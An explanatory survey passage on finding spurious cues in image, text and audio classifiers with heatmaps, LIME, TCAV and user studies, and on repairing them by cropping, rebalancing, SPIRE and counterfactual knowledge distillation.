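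*LIMEtree* (2020) returns to the husky photo and questions whether snow mattered. If LIME covers each patch with the patch's own average colour, a patch of snow turns off-white and still looks like snow. The prediction may then hardly change, in which case LIME gives the snow too little weight. This weakness in the method does not disprove the original result, because *LIMEtree* explained a different network, with classes such as "chihuahua", and Ribeiro and colleagues already knew from the 60 photos that their own classifier used snow.

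### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a much larger test with X-rays of hands and knees and photos of ten dog breeds. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on a planted tag, stripes or blurred background and which did not, then compared the explanations.

To compare heatmaps, they used structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated three measures:

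- The known-cue measure takes an input with the cue and a network that relies on it, and compares the heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high value means that the method finds the cue.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an input without the cue and compares the heatmaps of a reliant and a clean network. A high value means that a developer would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure takes an input with the cue and again compares the heatmaps of the two networks. A high value means that the clean network looks as faulty as the reliant one.

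A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the clean network's heatmap with an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. The table combines this variant with the known-cue measure, so every number is a similarity to that ideal heatmap. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, clean network | Hands, network relies on blur |
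|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photos, the plain gradient matched the ideal heatmap slightly better for the clean network than for the reliant one. A developer who saw a bright tag in a heatmap could not have told which network produced it. The blurred background was much harder to find, and the highest known-cue value for blur on any of the three datasets was only 0.35.

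The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For the tag on hand X-rays, they were 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Values below 0.4 count as weak similarity, so most heatmaps differed between the two networks even when the tag was absent. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown cue. That seems right for a developer who has no clean network for comparison. Two clean networks trained separately may also produce somewhat different heatmaps, so a difference alone need not indicate a fault.

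The researchers also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how strongly a class score responds when the activations move along a concept direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. However, someone has to choose the concepts. When the researchers tested only features a radiologist would look at, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV gave similar results for the reliant and clean networks. ACE, an extension of TCAV, proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

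Ranking training examples by their influence partly worked. When the test input had the cue and the network relied on it, more of the top-ranked examples had the cue too. But the share of top-ranked examples from the test input's class, a standard quality check for such rankings, also rose. A developer who used only that check would have trusted the faulty network more.

Attributions can also miss cues that have no specific location in the image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives sensitivity to geometric transformations as an example. If every photo in one class were slightly rotated, the rotation would affect the whole photo, so there would be no particular region to highlight.

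### Why heatmaps mark cues that a classifier ignores

One reason for false alarms is that some heatmaps depend very little on what the classifier has learned. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. Guided backpropagation and several related methods kept producing much the same heatmaps after the later layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation marks a conspicuous tag regardless of how the later layers use it, which may explain why it scored highest in the table both for clean networks and for those that relied on the tag.

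Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this idea on 9,600 photos of cats and dogs. They made three training sets: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photos where the watermark no longer predicted the class, so these networks had clearly used it. Networks trained on the second set had an AUC of about 0.89 whether or not the watermark predicted the class.

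The researchers then used five attribution methods to explain predictions on the same test photos with and without the watermark. For all three kinds of network, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test photo explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, depending on the method. Which of the two training sets the network had learned from explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

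Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding so that darker pixels had higher values. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with some explanation methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, adding the bright watermark now lowered the importance assigned to the area it covered. This is probably because these methods multiply a gradient or weight by the pixel's value, so pixels with large values tend to receive large contributions.

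Clark and colleagues use these results to dispute a famous success. They suggest that the heatmap may have highlighted the source tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photos because the tag was conspicuous, and that the researchers then checked the data and found that it also appeared with horses. This objection is fair if the heatmap is the only evidence, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also changed the Fisher vector classifier's labels by cutting out the tag and pasting it into another photo. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network's heatmap, which would be strange if heatmaps highlighted every conspicuous tag.

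The watermark study used only one type of network and only the default settings of each method. It also dropped the sign of each contribution, though the signs could have helped separate a watermark that consistently favours "dog" from one that doesn't.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false alarm. The networks that had never seen a watermark had an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary photos but 0.85 on photos where the watermark appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, although they could not have learned to associate it with a class. A heatmap that highlights the watermark correctly shows this effect, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that the networks had learned a shortcut.

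A feature may even be useful to a classifier without having any link to the label. In a constructed example, suppose a watermark lies across the horse's mane. One measurement, *a*, is the strength of the mane plus the brightness of the watermark, and another, *b*, is the brightness of the watermark alone. The classifier can recover the mane by calculating

*a* − *b* = (mane + watermark) − watermark = mane

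The classifier gives *b* a weight of −1, even if the watermark is equally common on horses and birds. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. An attribution will give *b* a contribution, and a developer who responds by deleting *b* will make the classifier worse. An intervention test avoids this mistake because adding a watermark to the photo raises *a* and *b* by the same amount, which leaves the score unchanged.

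### Signals that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) question how Adebayo and colleagues (2022) measured success. On small drawings of shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. A high similarity score may therefore mean very little. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so they cannot show which kind of explanation works best.

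Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier, which decides from a single explanation whether the explained network relies on a cue. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

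The cues included a small square in the corner and noise over the whole image. The scores below are for integrated gradients on two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects).

| Test image | dSprites, square | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class linked to the cue, cue present | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
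| Class linked to the cue, cue absent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Another class, cue present | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Another class, cue absent | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last row is the most surprising. On 3dshapes, the second classifier could identify a faulty network almost perfectly from the heatmap of an image with no cue, from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

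This shows that explanations of inputs without the cue can contain evidence of the fault, but it is much less helpful to a developer with one suspect network. The second classifier had learned from 140 networks whose faults were known, all trained on the same task, some with the same cue and some without it. A developer who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. The scores also differed a lot between the two sets of drawings, and photos are more varied than these drawings.

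A more recent benchmark, *Hide and Seek* (2026), varies how strongly a network relies on a shortcut instead of comparing only faulty and clean networks. The researchers planted the shortcut in a growing share of the training images. As the network depended more on it, a good explanation should have given less weight to the real concepts. The paper's own method did this, with correlations of 0.85 on photos of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three variants of PCBM, an older concept-based method, was reliable on both. The result is encouraging, but the researchers designed both the test and the method that did best on it.

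### What people do with explanations

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two randomly chosen groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

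| Explanation shown | Clean classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, not told | Clean classifier, told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about the cues, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, people became unsure about the classifier but did not clearly reject it. Influential training examples also lowered the rating of the clean classifier to 3, which suggests that they raised doubt in general more than they helped people detect the fault. Only the people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV results gave the faulty classifier a median rating below 3.

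In one part of the 2020 study, the researchers trained a network on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds without animals. Heatmaps from 15 methods had similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 with a target based on the background. When the target was a plain mask, the range was 0.06 to 0.70. By the more generous first measure, the heatmaps were good enough to expose the network's reliance on the background.

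Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold dog-breed classifiers. With gradient heatmaps, the median rating was 2 for a classifier that relied on the background and 4 for a sound one. The medians were the same with SmoothGrad, but with integrated gradients both classifiers got 3. People rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods in that order. Most of them said they had judged it by its wrong predictions, not by the heatmaps.

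Anyone who knows what a beagle looks like can easily spot a wrong label. But a classifier that relies on a spurious cue is usually right, so people have to notice the fault from the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine learning practitioners debug a classifier for ten bird species. The researchers had built in several faults, such as a cactus in every training photo of a gila woodpecker. Participants could use heatmaps, written descriptions of the highlighted features, and statistics on how often the classifier used each feature.

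Participants identified 3.5 faults and suitable repairs on average, and some experienced ones found 7. Others found none or one because they did not know where to start. Three participants who were very experienced in computer vision found fewer than two, partly because they did not want to look for faults in the features.

Most participants began with the errors and often forgot that a class with high accuracy could depend on the wrong features. They found such faults only when the researchers prompted them or when a heatmap of a correct prediction happened to appear next to an error they were studying. Some assumed that any feature highlighted in a correct prediction must be relevant. One participant decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, then looked only for further examples and missed the more specific faults. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to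 confirmation bias.

People seem to do better when they can compare two classifiers than when they have only the faulty one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second newsgroup classifier after removing many of the header words and names. Its held-out accuracy was lower than the original's (88.6% against 94.0%), but it did better on a new collection of web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side. They were good at identifying the second as the one that would work better in the real world, despite its lower held-out accuracy.

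### Finding the right input to explain

All of these methods work best when the input contains the cue. In the constructed bird-and-horse formula, for example, an untagged horse scores −3.5, and against an all-zero reference the explanation contains only the mane, at −1.5. The classifier seems to recognise horses by their manes, and a developer could look at hundreds of such explanations without suspecting the tag. Adebayo and colleagues add that, for heatmaps, the developer must also explain the class that the cue points to.

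Explanations can work well when the right input is easy to find. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough to every recording labelled "happy" in a set of emotional speech. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so the network had learned to use the coughs. The researchers explained its predictions with a method similar to LIME that silenced random stretches of each recording. The explanations separated the segments with coughs from the rest with an AUC of 0.92.

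Every "happy" recording contained a cough, so the researchers could have explained the prediction for any of them. The test also produced a mild version of the false-alarm problem. In one example, a network trained on the original speech gave the most weight to the word "great" but some to the added cough. Bolaños and colleagues think the cough did affect this network slightly, because its training data probably contained very few coughs.

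Looking at surprising errors is one way to find inputs with the cue. In the constructed collection, only 2% of the horse photos have a tag, but every horse photo that the classifier labels "bird" has one.

However, the classifier also labels the 10 untagged birds "horse", so only half of the surprising errors have a visible tag. Similarly, of the two misclassified photos in the wolf and husky study, only one contained snow. Against an all-zero reference, the explanation of an untagged bird contains only the feathers, which contribute +1.5 toward the correct class. Against the average photo, the missing tag contributes −2, but on a real heatmap this would appear as a highlighted patch of empty sky.

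The useful errors may also be missing from the test set. If the developer in the constructed example sets aside a random fifth of the photos, there is about an 11% chance that they include none of the 10 tagged horses. In some early COVID-19 collections, the source always matched the label, so the held-out images contained no exceptions. A developer can create exceptions by adding the cue to other images, but only if they know what the cue is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* did this by adding a patch that was already known to photos of ships.

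For text, *UNMASK* checks each feature on a list of candidates against the training examples whose labels contradict it. This avoids depending on a small test set, but a large network may have memorised those examples, which would hide its reliance on the feature.

Another approach is to choose a varied set of inputs without looking at the errors. Ribeiro and colleagues first explain every input in a collection and calculate the overall importance of each feature *j*:

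*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ |*w*ᵢⱼ|)

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that LIME gives to feature *j* in input *i*. They then pick inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance not yet covered. For the constructed photos, the tag's importance is √(500 × 4), or about 45, while the mane and the feathers each have about 27. The first photo picked will therefore have a tag. The method suits text, because the same word can appear in many documents. For photos, it needs a way to recognise that two patches show the same thing, and Ribeiro and colleagues left this for later work.

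Even a good set of errors may not identify the cue. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that a group of failures could come from one cue, several cues, or a lack of useful evidence in the images. A developer who finds the tag in one photo may stop looking before finding a second cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) therefore argues for combining attributions across a whole dataset, as SpRAy does, instead of relying on one image at a time. Combining attributions helps with visible cues that recur in the same place, but not when the attribution method can't show the cue, as with the blurred backgrounds.

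### Explanations that somebody has manipulated

The failures described so far were accidental, but someone can also make an explanation misleading on purpose, for example by altering the input. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that changes too small to see could produce almost any chosen heatmap while barely changing the network's output.

The other approach is to alter the classifier. LIME's greyed-out copies look different from ordinary photos. Suppose somebody adds a rule to the constructed classifier so that it ignores the tag whenever it detects grey patches. It would still label ordinary photos by their tags, but it would ignore the tag in almost all the copies, so LIME would give the tag a weight close to 0. Slack and colleagues used this principle in 2020 to fool both LIME and a version of SHAP.

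A developer who trained the classifier has little reason to expect such a trick, but someone checking another company's classifier has reason to, and should also test it on realistic edits. In the constructed case, cleanly removing the tag from an ordinary photo of a tagged horse leaves no grey patches, so the label would still change from "bird" to "horse".

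## Removing the cue by changing the training data

Once an intervention test has confirmed that a cue drives the predictions, the developer can change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, then retrain the classifier. The options below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Several of them leave traces in the edited data, and if a trace correlates with a label, the classifier can use it in place of the old cue.

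### Deleting or cropping the cue

If the cue is in a separate part of the input, such as a message header or a strip along the bottom of a photo, the developer can delete that part. The developer only needs to know where the cue is. In the constructed bird-and-horse collection, cutting the bottom strip off all 1,000 photos would remove the tag. Cutting it off only the 500 tagged photos would not help, because 490 of them show birds and the classifier could use the cropped photos' different proportions as a new cue.

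Cropping fails if the tag overlaps the animal or changes position between photos. It also fails if the cue is spread throughout the input, like the house style in Verma's news articles.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people who were not machine learning experts could clean up a text classifier by deleting words. They used the original newsgroup classifier, which had done poorly on the web pages about religion. Ten crowd workers each saw LIME explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and trained a new classifier for each worker. Five more workers then did the same for each of the ten new classifiers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

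The workers never saw the web pages, but average accuracy on those pages rose, and the differences between the classifiers shrank from round to round. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. The results were better when the researchers chose posts that together covered the most important words than when they chose posts at random. With the posts chosen for coverage, the workers removed about 200 words, and at least half the workers agreed on 174 of them.

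Text suits this method unusually well, because the workers could judge each word by its meaning.

### Painting over the cue

If cropping would cut off too much of the photo, the developer can paint over the cue, which requires the cue's outline in every photo. In the constructed collection, a grey box over each tag would leave 490 boxes on birds and 10 on horses, so "grey box means bird" would be exactly as accurate as the tag-only rule. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) warn in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* of a worse case, in which all the covered images come from one class and the box predicts the label perfectly. Painting the same box in the same corner of all 1,000 photos avoids the problem.

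An image generator can fill the area with plausible sky or grass instead. A person may not notice the repair, but *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traces a faint change across the whole image to how these generators compress the photo into a shorter code and then decode it. This alters pixels far from the painted area, which typically covered only about 4% of the picture in the images studied. A developer who repairs only the tagged photos could therefore leave this change in almost every bird photo. Copying the original pixels back outside the painted area would limit the problem, as would running every photo through the same generator.

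Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, subtract the cue instead of covering it. They write each image *x* as a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, such as short strokes:

*x* = *d*₀ + α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + … + α_K *d*_K

Here each *d*ⱼ is a pattern, αⱼ is the amount of it in the image, and *d*₀ is the part of the image the patterns don't capture. The method chooses the amounts so that most are zero. It then divides the classifier's score among the patterns, much as a heatmap divides it among pixels. The developer removes the cue by subtracting αⱼ*d*ⱼ for each pattern that makes it up. If a tag crosses a horse's leg, subtracting the tag's patterns should leave most of the leg intact.

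To test this, the researchers marked every training image of a handwritten 6 with a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places, or a small signature. They removed the patterns whose heatmaps overlapped the mark most and trained new networks. On test images with the marks spread evenly over all ten digits, the new networks scored within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks trained on clean images. The researchers also tried masking the pixels that layer-wise relevance propagation had highlighted, but the masking left grey shapes with sharp edges, and the retrained networks still relied partly on the mark.

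The test conditions favored the method. Schnake and colleagues gave it the exact location of the mark, and they varied the number of patterns removed while measuring accuracy on the evenly marked images. A developer would need such a test set to find the best number. Photos are also much harder to build from a dictionary than small digits.

### Putting the cue on every class

A developer who can add the cue to examples can spread it across the classes instead of removing it. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, did this for synthetic speech detectors. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce, so a detector can learn that a watermark means "fake". Adding such a watermark to 100 genuine recordings raised the share that one commercial detector labelled fake from 4% to 13%. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech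 with that watermark.

In their own experiment, the researchers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. When they trained a detector with a watermark on every fake, its equal error rate was 0.7% if the test fakes were also watermarked, but 31.2% if none of the test recordings were. They then trained a detector on the unmarked recordings plus a watermarked copy of each, genuine or fake. Its equal error rate on unmarked recordings was 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of a detector trained without watermarks. Adding a watermark to genuine speech changed the share that this new detector labelled fake by less than one percentage point.

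Müller and Debus had unmarked originals, so they did not have to erase anything. The constructed collection is harder to fix. To put tags on half the photos in each class, the developer would erase 240 tags from bird photos and paste 240 onto horse photos. Each group would then contain 250 photos, and the tag would no longer predict the class. But the edits could give the classifier a new cue, as the table shows.

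| Change to the constructed photos | Photos in each group | Traces of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Erase 240 tags from birds and paste 240 onto horses | 250 | Smudges only on birds, pasted edges only on horses |
| Keep every photo and add a copy with its tag erased or added | 500 | 98% of smudges on birds, 98% of pasted edges on horses |
| Crop the corner off every photo, then paste a tag onto half of each class | 250 | The same in both classes |

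The last option takes little more work than cropping alone, and it also teaches the classifier to ignore tags on future photos. However, it works only for a cue that the developer can copy, which rules out cues such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The pasted copies may also be too uniform, so that the classifier learns to ignore that one tag but still reacts to another agency's.

### Rebalancing the groups

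Rebalancing changes how much each photo counts in training without altering the photos themselves. It requires a group label for every training photo, so someone has to record whether each one contains the cue. The simplest version is subsampling, which *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines as drawing a random subset of each group so that every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the photos but multiplies each one's training error by a weight, chosen so that every group has the same total weight.

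Subsampling the constructed collection would leave 10 photos per group and discard the other 960. Reweighting would count each untagged bird and each tagged horse 49 times as much as a photo from a common group, so the tag-only rule would be right on only half the total weight. But a large network could still memorise the 20 rare photos.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that subsampling and reweighting matched the best specialised methods on standard test collections and trained faster. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A developer who can label only a few hundred photos should therefore probably label the validation set.

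Delzer and Bender point out that the smallest group limits subsampling, and that each additional cue splits the data further. Suppose that the constructed bird photos also have a coloured border 98% of the time, independently of the tag. The expected number of bird photos with neither the tag nor the border is 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2. There are probably none, in which case reweighting can't help because there are no examples in that group to weight.

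### Adding and removing objects with SPIRE

Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), adds edited images to the rare groups. Their main example is a network that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with every object outlined. Hiding the people in photos that showed both a racket and a person changed the network's prediction 63% of the time. The network detected 86.6% of the rackets in photos with people but only 41.2% of the rackets in photos without people.

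SPIRE sorts the photos into four groups by whether they show the racket, the person, both or neither. It then adds edited copies until rackets are equally common with and without people. If half of all photos show a racket, half show a person, and *p* is the share of photos with a person that also show a racket, SPIRE makes each kind of edit on a fraction

(2*p* − 1) / (2*p*)

of the photos in the two common groups. For *p* = 0.9, this is 0.44. The table shows the result for 200 photos, alongside an older method that removes either the racket or the person at random from each photo.

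| Group | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

After random removal, 62% of the photos with a person still show a racket, compared with 33% of those without a person. SPIRE makes the two shares equal. From the 90 photos with both a person and a racket, it makes 40 copies without the person and 40 without the racket, so the grey boxes left by its edits appear equally often with and without a racket. When *p* is well below 0.5, the boxes are no longer balanced, because every removal then produces a photo without a racket.

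On the full COCO dataset, SPIRE found 29 pairs of objects where hiding one changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Correcting for all 29 at once had a modest effect. Average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on test data where the cue object no longer helped, but fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on ordinary test data.

The improvement was much larger for a classifier that relied on planes to tell runways from streets. Of the same two measures, the first rose from 48.9% to 83.2% and the second fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. No edit could turn a street into a runway, so Plumb and colleagues removed the planes from every photo that had them and added planes to every other photo. This left the grey boxes mostly on runways. They tested only on unedited photos, so the improvement can't come from the boxes.

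SPIRE needs object outlines, or at least another model that can find the cue. In skin lesion images where the cue was a coloured sticker beside the lesion, the researchers located the stickers automatically, and SPIRE raised average precision on balanced data from 71.0% to 76.4%. This result is less certain because too few malignant lesions had stickers, so some of the test images had to be edited.

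### Collecting or generating the missing photos

Collecting real examples for the rare groups takes the most work of the options. The constructed collection would need 480 more untagged birds and 480 more tagged horses. Real photos contain no traces of editing, but their source can become a cue. If all the new horses came from one website and all the new birds from another, the classifier could learn to recognise the websites.

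Extra training data can backfire in medicine. *When More is Less* (2023) added a second hospital's data to a training set and then tested on that same hospital, which should have been the easiest test, but worst-group performance fell in 43% of cases. The researchers attribute this to new spurious correlations, like the one between hospital and pneumonia in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied.

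Generating the missing photos is cheaper but has a similar flaw. Suppose the developer fills the two rare groups with 480 synthetic untagged birds and 480 synthetic tagged horses. The tag alone now predicts nothing. But a classifier that can tell synthetic photos from real ones could use this rule:

- real photo with a tag: bird
- real photo without a tag: horse
- synthetic photo with a tag: horse
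- synthetic photo without a tag: bird

It would be right on 1,940 of the 1,960 photos, or 99%, without using the animal. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proved that no choice of synthetic photos can rule this out. The real photos keep their original imbalance whatever the developer adds, so the cue and the photo's origin together always help predict the label.

Qraitem and colleagues address this by training in two stages, first on a balanced set of synthetic photos and then on the real ones. Because the two kinds are never mixed during training, telling them apart doesn't help the network predict the label. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 20% over earlier methods on two face datasets and one animal dataset. However, the real photos in the second stage are still unbalanced, so the network may learn the cue again. The researchers therefore combine their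 method with others, such as reweighting.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

The methods so far require the developer to name the cue. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses the classifier's own counterfactual explanations to find it and to produce the missing photos. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method works as follows:

1. Take a training photo and choose a different class as the target.
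2. Generate a minimally changed version that the classifier assigns to the target class.
3. Show both versions to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has really changed.
4. If it has not, the flip is false. Add the changed photo to the training data with its original label.
5. If the true class has changed, discard the new photo, since it usually belongs to a group that is already large.
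6. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data and repeat.

For a tagged bird in the constructed collection, the smallest change that flips the classifier's label is removing the tag. The teacher still labels the edited photo a bird, so it joins the training data as an untagged bird. Likewise, an untagged horse gains a tag and joins as a tagged horse. The 980 common photos produce 490 new examples for each of the two rare groups, which makes the four groups almost equal in size.

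This method can work even when a group is empty, because it makes the new untagged birds from tagged ones. If every bird had a tag and no horse did, subsampling and reweighting would have no untagged birds or tagged horses to use, but removing the tag would still change the classifier's answer. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the method remained effective on two datasets in which the cue matched the label perfectly.

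Since held-out accuracy can't show when to stop, the researchers calculate

feedback accuracy = true flips / all flips

on the validation photos and keep the version of the classifier with the highest value. In the first round of the constructed example, all the flips of common photos are false and the value is 0. It rises as the classifier begins to change its answer only when the animal changes.

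The 2025 study tested the method on five datasets. The first four had only 1,000 training images each and a 0.96 correlation between cue and label.

| Task | Cue | Average group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% |
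| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of follicle in rat ovaries | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The method's main advantage is that it can change cues a developer can't crop out or paint over, such as a follicle's size. Growing follicles have extra layers of cells, but they are also usually larger, so a rule based on size alone would be right on 82% of the 1,507 images. A generator can draw the same follicle larger or smaller.

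The generator is also the main technical difficulty. It is a diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise, and its output has to look like realistic examples of the images being classified. Three older ways of generating the changed images were unreliable. On the tissue slides, none raised average group accuracy above the original 55.3%, and one lowered it to 48.4%. The number of images needed also grows quickly with the number of classes, because each flip covers only one change of class, so ten classes would require nine flips per photo.

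The teacher has to judge every generated image, which could mean thousands in each round. The teacher needs to know the subject but not machine learning, so a biologist could do it. In most of the experiments, however, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a developer who had such data would hardly need the repair. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a smaller test on the squares, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

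The warning from Qraitem and colleagues applies here. In the constructed example, every generated photo without a tag is a bird and every one with a tag is a horse. A classifier that recognised the generator's traces could use this pattern, so the developer should test the repaired classifier on unaltered photos.

### Wrong approvals and cues left behind

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many mistakes a checker can make before such a repair fails. The dangerous mistake is to approve an edit that changed the animal while keeping the old label, so that a photo of a horse enters the training data as a "bird". In a simplified linear model with one cue still unrepaired, the share of wrong approvals has to stay below

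δ\* = (*p* − *q*) / (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is how often the real feature agrees with the label in training and *q* is how often the remaining cue does. For *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.9, the limit is 5.6%. If the edits cover every cue, *q* becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

Repairing only one of several cues can also make the classifier wrong on some photos it previously got right. Suppose that, for a photo of a horse, the animal contributes 3 points towards the correct label, a border contributes 2 points towards it, and a tag contributes 4 points against it. The total is 1, so the answer is correct. If the developer repairs only the border, it no longer contributes any points, so the total falls to −1 and the answer is wrong. For a horse whose border and tag both point to "bird", the same repair raises the total from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that, in the simplified model, repairing more cues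 never lowers worst-group accuracy, although accuracy may fall for individual groups.

Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern. When software proposed, made and checked the edits, the repaired networks did better than ordinarily trained ones on five of six benchmarks, but worse than networks repaired with exact edits.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns in its survey of repair methods that a network may also switch to a cue nobody has noticed. Testing the repaired classifier only on the old cue would not reveal this.

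### When removing a cue lowers accuracy

Khani and Liang (2020) argue in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can do harm even if the remaining features fully determine the label. This is because, when a model has more features than training examples, the examples leave its predictions on some inputs undetermined, and the cue affects those predictions.

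In their smallest example, the label is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the cue is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Training picks the smallest weights that fit, measured by the sum of their squares. Without the cue, the model predicts 2*z*₁ and ignores *z*₂. With the cue, it splits the weight and predicts

*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂

The correct weight for *z*₂ is 2. The model with the cue is closer to this weight when α is between 0 and 4, so removing the cue increases the error. If α is negative or above 4, removing the cue reduces the error.

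The general condition, for linear models trained on data without noise, has two parts:

sign(βᵀΠθ) = sign(βᵀ*A*θ) and |βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)| < 2 × |βᵀ*A*θ / βᵀ*A*β|

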